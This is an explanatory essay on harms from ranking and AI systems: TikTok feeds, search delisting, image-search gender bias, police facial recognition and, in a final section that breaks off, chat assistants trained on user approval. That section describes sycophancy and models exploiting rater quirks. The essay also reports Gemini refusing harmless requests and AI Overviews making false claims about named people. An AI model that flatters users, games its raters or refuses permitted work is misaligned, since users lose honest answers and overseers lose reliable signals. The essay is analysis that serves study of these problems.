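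Evidence about social media as a whole points to small average effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2023) reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

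These results are compatible with serious harm to a small minority of users. If a feed made 1% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, which most experiments would miss. The Commission's case is about such a minority. However, its claim is hard to test, because people who are already unhappy may watch more sad videos. The feed would then reflect their mood and might also worsen it.

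TikTok's test of the safety change it withheld could have provided better evidence than any of these studies, since it randomly assigned millions of people to a feed with or without protection against repetition. But the reporting mentions only measures of engagement, and the senators have asked for the full results. The companies hold most of the relevant data, which is an argument for putting more of the burden of proof on them. MLex's *Under-13s shouldn't be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026) describes a report for the Commission that recommends requiring providers to demonstrate that their services are safe for minors.

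### Addictive design and the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission has also objected to how platforms keep people watching, whatever the videos are about. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok called that account "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Removing infinite scroll and autoplay would probably reduce the number of videos people watch, but it would not make the selection more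 varied.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would deal with both problems for minors. It would forbid social media and video platforms to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). These protections would apply by default unless the platform had established that a user was over 18. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

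Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired another of its rules, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. This is weaker than the complete ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors that members of the European Parliament had earlier demanded, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The rule's effect would depend largely on how regulators interpreted "solely", because a platform might comply by adding a "not interested" signal with so little weight that viewing time still determined almost everything a child saw.

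## Search results that are relevant but contested

Users tell a search engine what they are looking for, whereas a feed has to infer what they want. Even so, a relevant search result can be wrong to show. An employer who searches for an applicant's name may find a page that is true but decades out of date, and a student who searches for pictures of an occupation may come away with a stereotype. A search engine that is better at finding relevant pages makes the employer's case worse. In the student's case, the usual measures of quality do not define a good set of pictures, and they may give stereotyped pictures a high score.

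### How search engines measure relevance

Search companies pay people to judge how well pages answer sample queries, for example on a scale from 0 (useless) to 3 (ideal). Engineers treat these relevance judgements as the right answers when they test a ranking. The judgements are a proxy, because they record what a rater thinks a typical searcher wants.

A common score is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). It adds up the ratings of the results but gives less weight to those further down, since fewer people look at them. If r₁ is the rating of the first result, r₂ that of the second and so on:

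DCG = r₁ / log₂(2) + r₂ / log₂(3) + r₃ / log₂(4) + …

Suppose an employer searches for an applicant's name and the engine finds four pages. The table compares two rankings, with invented ratings in brackets.

| Position | Weight | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Professional profile (3) | Professional profile (3) |
| 2 | 0.63 | Page about a namesake (0) | Old notice about debts (2) |
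| 3 | 0.50 | Recent interview (1) | Recent interview (1) |
| 4 | 0.43 | Old notice about debts (2) | Page about a namesake (0) |
| DCG | | 4.36 | 4.76 |

The new ranking puts the pages in the best possible order, so its normalised score (its DCG divided by the highest possible DCG) rises from 0.92 to 1. For the applicant, this improvement moves the debt notice from last place to second. Removing the notice would cut the score to 3.63 / 4.76, or 0.76.

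The formula leaves out the applicant's interests because the raters consider only what the searcher wants. They could rate the notice 0 to protect the applicant, but that rating would not be based on what employers look for.

### True pages about a named person

Inimõigustegiid's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* summarises a real case of this kind that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia published two announcements of forced property sales to recover social security debts, one of which concerned Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put them online. In 2009 Costeja González asked the newspaper to remove them because the matter had been over for years, but it refused, saying that publication had been lawful. He then asked Google to remove the links. Spain's data protection agency supported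 his complaint against Google but not against the newspaper, and a Spanish court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

The Court ruled in May 2014 that a search engine is responsible for how it processes personal data on other people's pages, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014). It reasoned that a search on a name assembles scattered facts into a profile of a person that would otherwise be very hard to put together, so the search can intrude on privacy more than the original publication did. The newspaper's right to publish a page therefore did not by itself give Google the right to show it in search results.

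The Court also held that keeping accurate and lawfully published information in the results can become unlawful over time. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the test is whether the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". "Relevant" means something different here than in a test of search quality. A debt notice may be what an employer hopes to find, and so relevant to the query, even if there is no longer a justification for showing it to everyone who looks up the name.

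According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the judgment, a person's rights "as a rule" override the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for that person's name. The exception is when the public has a stronger claim, for example because of the person's role in public life.

By mid-February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests to remove 6,809,234 web addresses from its search results. It had removed 3,028,798 of them, or 51.3% of those it had decided on. It received about 178,000 requests in the year to February 2025, up from 119,000 in the year to February 2020. In Poland, requests rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, and Polskie Radio reports that Google approves about half.

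Google also publishes anonymised examples of its decisions, including two that did not depend on whether the pages were relevant to a search for the person's name. An Austrian had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over nationalist lyrics on a fraternity's flyer. Google removed 12 links about the Austrian because the person had been a student with no involvement in politics. It kept 11 links about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice.

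### Later rulings on scope, order and accuracy

The 2014 judgment did not specify where in the world links must be removed. In 2015 the French regulator CNIL told Google to remove links from its search results everywhere, which Google contested, according to Search Engine Land. In September 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law requires a search engine to remove links only from its versions for EU countries, and to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The court did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* confirms that people elsewhere may still see a removed link on a non-European version.

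A second ruling on the same day dealt with old reports of criminal proceedings. Even where the public interest justifies keeping a link to such a report, the search engine must order the results to reflect the person's current legal position. If a court has acquitted someone, for instance, a page about the acquittal must come first. This remedy changes the ranking without hiding anything, and may suit many cases better than removal.

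A search company cannot easily tell whether an article is false. In December 2022 the Court held that Google must remove a link if the person requesting removal provides evidence that the information, or a substantial part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not need to win a case against the publisher first, and Google does not have to investigate the facts. The Court added that Google must assess thumbnail photographs separately from the articles they come from, because a picture shown out of context can intrude more on someone's privacy.

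Canada may adopt a similar right. In August 2026 its privacy commissioner asked the Federal Court to make Google stop showing certain articles about a dropped criminal charge in searches for one person's name, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026). Karadeglija (2026), in *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’*, reports that the person described facing social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault as a result. More accurate ranking would show such articles to more employers and neighbours.

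### The free-expression objection

Critics called the 2014 ruling a violation of press freedom, The Independent reported that year. Removing links to lawful journalism limits its audience even if the articles stay online, because few people will find them. *Five years of the right to be forgotten* points out that the ruling also leaves a private company to decide when privacy outweighs public access to lawful information. It cites a letter in which 80 academics asked for more data on how search companies make these decisions.

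The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives the usual reply to this objection, which is that the article remains on its original site and people can still find it with other search terms. Other search terms help a historian studying forced sales in the 1990s, but they are of little use to someone who is checking a prospective business partner and knows only the name. For that person the page has in effect disappeared, which is what the remedy is meant to achieve. The objection therefore has some merit in every case, and the public interest exception has to address it.

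How well this works depends on how well Google decides each request. Google has refused nearly half of the requested removals it has considered, so it does not seem to remove links just to avoid trouble. A person whose request fails can ask a data protection authority to review it, and Google notifies website owners of removals where possible. But nobody represents the readers who would have wanted the page. People with professional help may also do better. Search Engine Land reports that the 1,000 most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, accounted for 14.6% of requests but 20.8% of removals.

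Applicants have complaints too. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* describes a ruling that Google's standardised, automated replies did not comply with EU data protection law. The court gave Google until 15 November 2026 to change its process. Google says it reviews requests manually. That may be true, but an applicant who gets a stock reply can't tell what the reviewer considered or how to contest the decision.

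### Pictures of occupations

Image searches for an occupation can mislead people about who does the job, even though they do not single out anyone. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 pictures for each of 45 occupations with US employment figures. For an occupation in which half the workers were women, its model predicted that women would appear in about 45% of the pictures (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The paper also found weaker evidence that the pictures exaggerated existing imbalances, making mostly male occupations look even more male. Raters judged pictures of the minority sex in an occupation as less professional and less appropriate. For example, many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were sexualised caricatures.

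The researchers then showed people sets of eight pictures with different proportions of men and women, and asked how well each set matched the occupation. People gave higher ratings to sets with more of the occupation's majority gender, even after adjusting for how professional or attractive the chosen picture looked. These ratings are very close to the relevance judgements that search companies collect, so an engine tuned to them could learn to exaggerate the majority gender's share. The study cannot show how far that would go, because the researchers assumed a straight-line effect and so could not tell whether people preferred an accurate share of women to an exaggerated one.

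*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, collected Google's top 100 pictures for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles in August 2020. For the 685 occupations matched to official US figures, the average share of men was 54% in the workforce and 57.5% in the pictures. As in the earlier study, the average distortion was small. News text about the same occupations did not lean towards either sex on average, partly because a sentence about a doctor need not mention the doctor's sex, whereas a photograph usually shows it.

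Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, ran image searches for the word "person" in local languages, first in 37 countries and then in 52. Men made up about 90% of the people pictured in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. The share of men tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality, and inequality explained roughly a quarter of the variation between the 52 countries. The results were not very stable, since figures for the countries searched in both rounds had a correlation of only 0.60 after three months.

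### Effects on what people believe

Pictures changed people's beliefs in all the experiments, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, showed them a page of altered image search results and asked again. Raising the share of women in the pictures by 20 percentage points raised the estimates by only about 1.4 points. People's ideas about these occupations were already fairly accurate before they saw the pictures.

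Vlasceanu and Amodio found a larger effect with occupations that most Americans have never heard of, such as peruker (a wig-maker). They showed 130 people sets of pictures in which either 90% or 50% of the people were male, then asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. Participants chose a woman 31% of the time after the mostly male pictures and 58% of the time after the balanced ones. They were also more likely to pick a female candidate in an imaginary hiring decision after the balanced pictures. Pictures probably matter most to people who know little about a job, which would include many children choosing a career. However, participants gave all of these answers immediately after seeing the pictures, and real employers know more about the jobs they fill.

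In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 423 people used Google to find either pictures or news descriptions of 22 occupations. Afterwards, those who had searched for pictures associated the occupations with one sex more strongly than those who had searched for descriptions, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants ran their own searches, which makes the setting more realistic, but they also chose which pictures to upload, so the effect reflects both Google's ranking and their own expectations. The researchers regard their results on unconscious bias as only suggestive.

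Search results can distort age as well as sex. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed about 1.4 million images and videos and found that women looked younger than men on every platform, although US figures show no systematic age gap between working men and women. Women in sales were older than men in every year checked, but they looked younger in Google's images. In an experiment with 459 people, those who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated its workers' ages as 1.75 years lower than a control group did, and those who uploaded a picture of a man estimated them as 0.64 years higher. An engine could therefore show the right number of women and still mislead people about their age.

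### Three standards for a set of pictures

Calling a set of pictures biased assumes a standard for what the set should look like. Results could match the workforce, match the pictures available online, or show equal numbers of men and women. Suppose women make up 20% of the workers in an occupation but appear in only 10% of the suitable pictures online. A page of ten pictures would then include two women by the first standard, one by the second and five by the third.

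If all ten pictures show real workers and raters judge each one separately, DCG gives every page the same score. Separate ratings don't capture the gender imbalance because it is a property of the whole set, like the repetition in a TikTok feed. If the raters instead share the preferences that Kay and colleagues measured, the page with the fewest women scores highest.

Matching what is online is the easiest standard to meet, and it suits a researcher studying the web itself. But it presents the choices of bloggers, advertisers and stock photo agencies as facts about the occupation. Matching the workforce is better for someone who wants to know who does the job, though it still requires choosing a country and year. Equal numbers would give a teacher making a careers poster more pictures of women to choose from, but could also lead people to think an occupation had no imbalance to correct.

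Kay and colleagues decline to choose among several similar standards. For a plain search on an occupation, matching the workforce's gender ratio seems the best default because it is the least likely to mislead people. The case for showing equal numbers of men and women is stronger when the searcher wants examples to use rather than information. Some results fail more than one standard. About half of all people are women, so matching the population and showing equal numbers give nearly the same results for the word "person", and results that are 90% men fail both standards. None of the standards justifies showing female construction workers as caricatures.

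### Google's blanket correction in Gemini

In February 2024 Google had to withdraw a correction that ignored these differences. The company had tuned its chatbot Gemini to show a range of ethnicities and other characteristics when it created pictures of people. That made sense for a request such as "a football player", which could describe almost anyone. But users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar errors. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within weeks of launching the feature and began to restore it about six months later.

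Google explained that its tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. The tuning had also made the model so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. The model applied the equal-numbers standard, or something like it, to every picture, even when the historical record showed who should appear. The mistake was ethical as well as factual, since pictures of a diverse Nazi army misrepresent a regime that persecuted and murdered people because of their race.

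An obvious fix is to vary people's characteristics only when the request leaves them open. This would handle the soldiers, but many requests leave those characteristics only partly open. A picture of "a surgeon in 1950" could truthfully show a woman, but few surgeons then were women, so ten such pictures with five women would mislead. The system therefore needs historical knowledge and a standard for how to represent people, and better engineering can supply only the knowledge. Stanford University (2025) similarly notes that the researchers who studied age criticise companies for relying too much on simplistic filters.

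### When AI writes the answer

Search engines increasingly put an AI-written answer above the list of links, which creates a new risk for named people and companies. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The court viewed the summaries as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). On that view, Google cannot treat them as search results that only point to someone else's statements. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

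*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July a US court refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI. The decision only lets the case continue. Such errors may not be rare. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) cites a study that found AI Overviews regularly gave incorrect information and made claims their cited sources did not support.

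Better performance would remove this kind of harm, because an accurate system would not invent a link to a scam, but it would not help someone like Costeja González. Even an ideal summary of the four pages about the job applicant might mention the old debts in its second sentence, where the employer would see them without clicking. Delisting is also poorly suited to AI answers, because it only removes a link from searches on a name, and a model that learned about the debts in training could still repeat them. The person would need a right to stop the system from mentioning the debts unprompted, which is harder to define and to check.

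Occupations are difficult because an AI system often gives one answer instead of a page of ten. Suppose 80% of workers in an occupation are men and the system draws one picture for each user. If a test counts a picture as correct when the person drawn is the same sex as a randomly chosen worker, a system that always draws a man scores 80%. A system that draws men 80% of the time and women 20% of the time scores only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The most accurate system on this test therefore never shows a woman in the occupation.

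Written answers can contain similar assumptions. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024, using the small model GPT-4o mini. It made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger than those with male names and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older men the highest marks, although the differences were small. Newer models may do better, but users would struggle to notice a fault like this because each résumé looks reasonable by itself.

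## Live facial recognition after its accuracy improved

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In 2020, 87.5% of the alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in London were false, according to deployment records that South West Londoner cites. By 2025 the figure was 0.56%. This improvement answers some objections to the technology but makes others more serious.

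### From a face to an alert

The software finds each face in the video, and a neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, usually several hundred. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. The software compares this list with the list for each photograph on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.

As a simplified example, suppose each list has three numbers, and the score is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. A passer-by with the list (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 against a watchlist face with (0.8, 0.6, 0), but only 0.48 against one with (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the threshold is 0.9, only the first pair triggers an alert. An officer then looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) deletes the biometric data immediately, according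 to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026).

A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the scores are not probabilities, so a threshold of 55 does not mean a 55% chance of a match.

A longer watchlist also causes more false alerts, because each photograph is another chance for a wrong match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* describes a simple model that fits most search algorithms. If each comparison has a probability f of a wrong match and the watchlist has N photographs, the chance that someone who is not on the list triggers an alert is:

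False alert rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

When the result is small, it is close to N × f, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts.

### What a lower false alert rate changes

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system finds 9 of the 10. The false alert rate is the share of the other 99,990 people whom the system wrongly flags.

| False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | People scanned |
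|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 1 | 90% | 100,000 |

At the higher rate, officers who acted on every alert would stop about 11 people by mistake for each person they were looking for. At the lower rate, they would stop one person by mistake in the whole day. At either rate, the police scan the same 99,990 people who are not on the list.

### From *Gender Shades* to current tests

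The best-known evidence of bias in face software is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. On photographs of 1,270 politicians from Africa and Europe, the programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These are not error rates for identification, because a program that gets someone's sex wrong may still match two photographs of that person correctly.

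The study led to tests of identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In 2019 NIST reported that many algorithms for comparing two photographs wrongly matched African and East Asian faces far more often than Eastern European ones, in some cases 100 times as often. However, some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives between groups, according to the summary reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

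Algorithms have improved a lot since then. Grother, a NIST scientist, describes "broad durable gains" in one company's algorithms between 2017 and 2026. In ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), another company reports cutting its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% in a year. Performance still varies between products, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists the gaps between groups separately for each algorithm.

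Grother also warns about old algorithms still in use. When the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Britain's Police National Database, which officers use to search for faces from recorded images, the database still relied on software from 2020. DIGIT reports that in some circumstances the software's false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has bought a replacement that police forces can start using in 2027.

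The most detailed recent test of live recognition is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which examines the software that Essex Police uses. It uses videos from 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras among the crowds in London and Cardiff. Researchers compared the videos with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs.

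| Group | Recall, threshold 55 | False alert rate, threshold 55 | False alert rate, threshold 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 87.8% | 0.83% | 5.02% |
| Black men | 94.3% | 0.20% | 1.76% |
| Asian women | 89.2% | 0% | 0.75% |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 0.22% | 0.67% |
| White women | 88.8% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 86.5% | 0% | 0.23% |
| Everyone | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1.20% |

Real watchlists are much shorter. With 18,000 photographs, NPL expects an overall false alert rate of 0.017% at threshold 55, or 17 false alerts in the example above. With 1,800 photographs, there would be about two.

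NPL calls the software equitable at threshold 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But that threshold produced only seven false alerts, involving three people, which NPL acknowledges is too few to reveal a difference. At threshold 50 and below, the gap in false alerts was significant. The test is therefore better evidence that false alerts are rare than that they are equally common across groups.

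The recall figures may also overstate how many people the system would find in ordinary use. NPL photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the same day as the videos and asked them not to look down at their phones. When University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Essex, the system found only 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. At that rate, it would find five of the ten people in the example above instead of nine.

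In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth report that the system in the Cambridge study was significantly more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than others. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. If errors were equally likely for everyone, that would happen about 4% of the time. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which seems too reassuring.

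In London, the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and gave 10 false alerts, or fewer than 1 in 300,000. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about 1% of the time. The cause could be the software or a watchlist with many Black faces, which would give Black passers-by more chances of a wrong match.

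### The police case

The police mainly argue that the cameras find dangerous people whom officers were already looking for. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. By April 2026 the total since the Met began using the technology was over 2,100, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

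The Met also tried cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap. Essex Police says the technology saves officers' time and is often less intrusive than other ways of finding people. The second claim is plausible for people who are not on the watchlist, since a momentary scan is less intrusive than being stopped and questioned by an officer.

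The arrest figures show that the cameras find wanted people, but not how many of them the police would have caught anyway. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area compared with the previous year. Without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false alert rate was very low, but the system is useful only if wanted people walk past the cameras and it recognises them.

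### Objections that better accuracy answers

The clearest objection is that police stop the wrong people. In February 2024, the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, to a photograph of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he had shown them several identity documents.

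Better software makes such stops rarer, though siblings are hard to tell apart because their faces are alike. Better conduct by officers would also have helped Thompson. The Met says none of its ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest, and officers did not stop four of the people flagged.

Higher accuracy also reduces the harm from unequal errors. If false alerts become rare enough, even a group with several times the average rate will have few of them. Gaps in recall between groups shrink too, since a system that found everyone on the watchlist would have the same recall for every group.

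Police still have to decide how many false alerts they will accept to find one more person. Essex Police asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser whether to lower the threshold from 55 to 51. He replied that increasing the share of watchlist people found by 1.7 percentage points was not necessarily worth increasing the false alert rate by 0.23 points. The 0.23 figure matches NPL's results for the list of 180,000 photographs, so the increase for a list of 18,000 would be about 0.023 points. In the example with 100,000 passers-by, that means 23 more false alerts to find 0.17 more people, or about 135 false alerts for each extra person found. This might be worthwhile in a search for a kidnapper, but probably not for a shoplifter.

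### Objections that grow with accuracy

Other objections concern what the police can do when the system identifies people correctly. People in a crowd are normally anonymous to the police. Facial recognition removes that anonymity for people on the watchlist, and everyone else has to trust the police to keep the list narrow and delete their scans. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, calls the technology a "mass surveillance tool" that could make London feel like an open prison.

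Errors currently limit how long a watchlist can usefully be. NPL's results at threshold 55 imply roughly one wrong match per 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a list of a million photographs would produce about 1,000 false alerts among 100,000 passers-by, too many for officers to investigate properly. Software 100 times as accurate would produce about 10, making it as practical to watch for a million people as it is to watch for 10,000 now. A defender of the technology can rightly reply that anonymity should be protected by the law rather than by bad software, but the law then has to become stronger as the software improves.

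Even a system that never makes a mistake can deter people from protesting, because they fear being correctly identified. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, made this argument when she and Thompson challenged the Met in court. In 2020 a protester might reasonably have expected the cameras to fail, but that expectation is less reasonable now. It is uncertain how many people stay away from protests for this reason, and the court excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence because it was opinion.

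Accurate recognition also gives the police more power over minorities. If police have arrested members of one community more often for the same behaviour, more of them are likely to be on watchlists, and the cameras will find more of them even if every match is correct. This is hard to check in Essex, where the force does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. A government can also target a minority deliberately. Paul Mozur's *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* (2019), in the New York Times, described Chinese police using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. More accurate software would make that persecution more effective.

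The success of live facial recognition also encourages new uses. The British government is increasing the number of police vans with facial recognition from 10 to 50, and the Met is testing handheld devices, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The Met also planned to put fixed cameras in London's West End by the end of 2026.

Police are also scanning for more reasons. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 79 stops followed correct matches but led to no such arrest, so better recognition would not have prevented them. Many people would approve of these checks.

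### What the law limits

The first major British case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, was decided mostly on grounds other than accuracy. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of the cameras in Cardiff, including once near a protest at an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, its data protection impact assessment was inadequate, and it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. Better software could not have fixed the force's rules. But the court rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because it considered the effect on Bridges negligible.

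The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition mainly by purpose. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using the technology in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes, or suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder and rape, or to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life. A country must pass a law to allow these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. The listed crimes do not include burglary, for which the Met has made arrests using live facial recognition. A watchlist for burglary suspects would therefore be illegal in the EU even if the system never made a mistake. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which face looser rules.

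The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. Without this rule, a company could identify almost anyone with a photograph online, and more pictures of each person would probably make its matches more reliable.

British law is more permissive. The Met adopted a new policy in September 2024 that allows live facial recognition in crime hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. In April 2026 the High Court rejected Thompson and Carlo's challenge, holding that the policy limits officers' discretion clearly enough. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the court said it was not judging the merits of the technology. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that this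 narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Thompson said he would seek to challenge the ruling, according to LBC.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law specific to facial recognition. An independent watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, and police would have to use software that had passed independent tests for bias. They could use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people "could be present in an area". That is nearly always true in a busy part of London, so the condition may rule out few deployments unless the government tightens it.

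William Webster, the commissioner who monitors police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, broadly welcomes the plans. But in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable. Webster also expects facial recognition to spread to drones and officers' body-worn cameras, and wants Parliament to be able to bring new technologies under the law as they appear.

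## Chat assistants trained on user approval

Many questions people ask a chat assistant, such as whether they were right to shout at a friend, have no agreed answer, so testers can't count mistakes in the replies as they can with a facial recognition system. Developers therefore train assistants partly on whether people like the replies. This makes the assistants more pleasant to use, but it can also teach them to agree with users who are wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it agreed with users too readily, although users had liked it in trials.

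### How ratings shape an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the training process. Developers start with a model that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. They fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. These signals include whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

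As with the ranking formula on X, a lot depends on the weights. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One reply points out the flaw, and another praises the plan's real strengths but omits it. The scores in this example are invented, and accuracy always has a weight of 1.

| Reply | Accuracy | User approval | Reward if approval has a weight of 0.5 | Reward if approval has a weight of 1.5 |
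|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

Training favours the reply that points out the flaw when approval has the lower weight, but favours the praise when approval has the higher weight. Measuring approval more precisely would not help, because this user actually prefers the praise.

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can exploit quirks in the people who rate it, so that its answers look better without being better. Ratings are probably least reliable as a proxy for quality when the user most needs correcting, because a user who is mistaken may mark down the correction. A thumbs-up is also closer to a stated preference than to a revealed one, so asking people what they want does not avoid the problem.

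User ratings are unlikely to fully explain why chat assistants flatter users. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seemed to come from the initial training and the fine-tuning on examples rather than from reinforcement learning. They do not extend this finding to other companies' models. If it holds more widely, a model could learn flattery from the example answers before any user has rated its responses.

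### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

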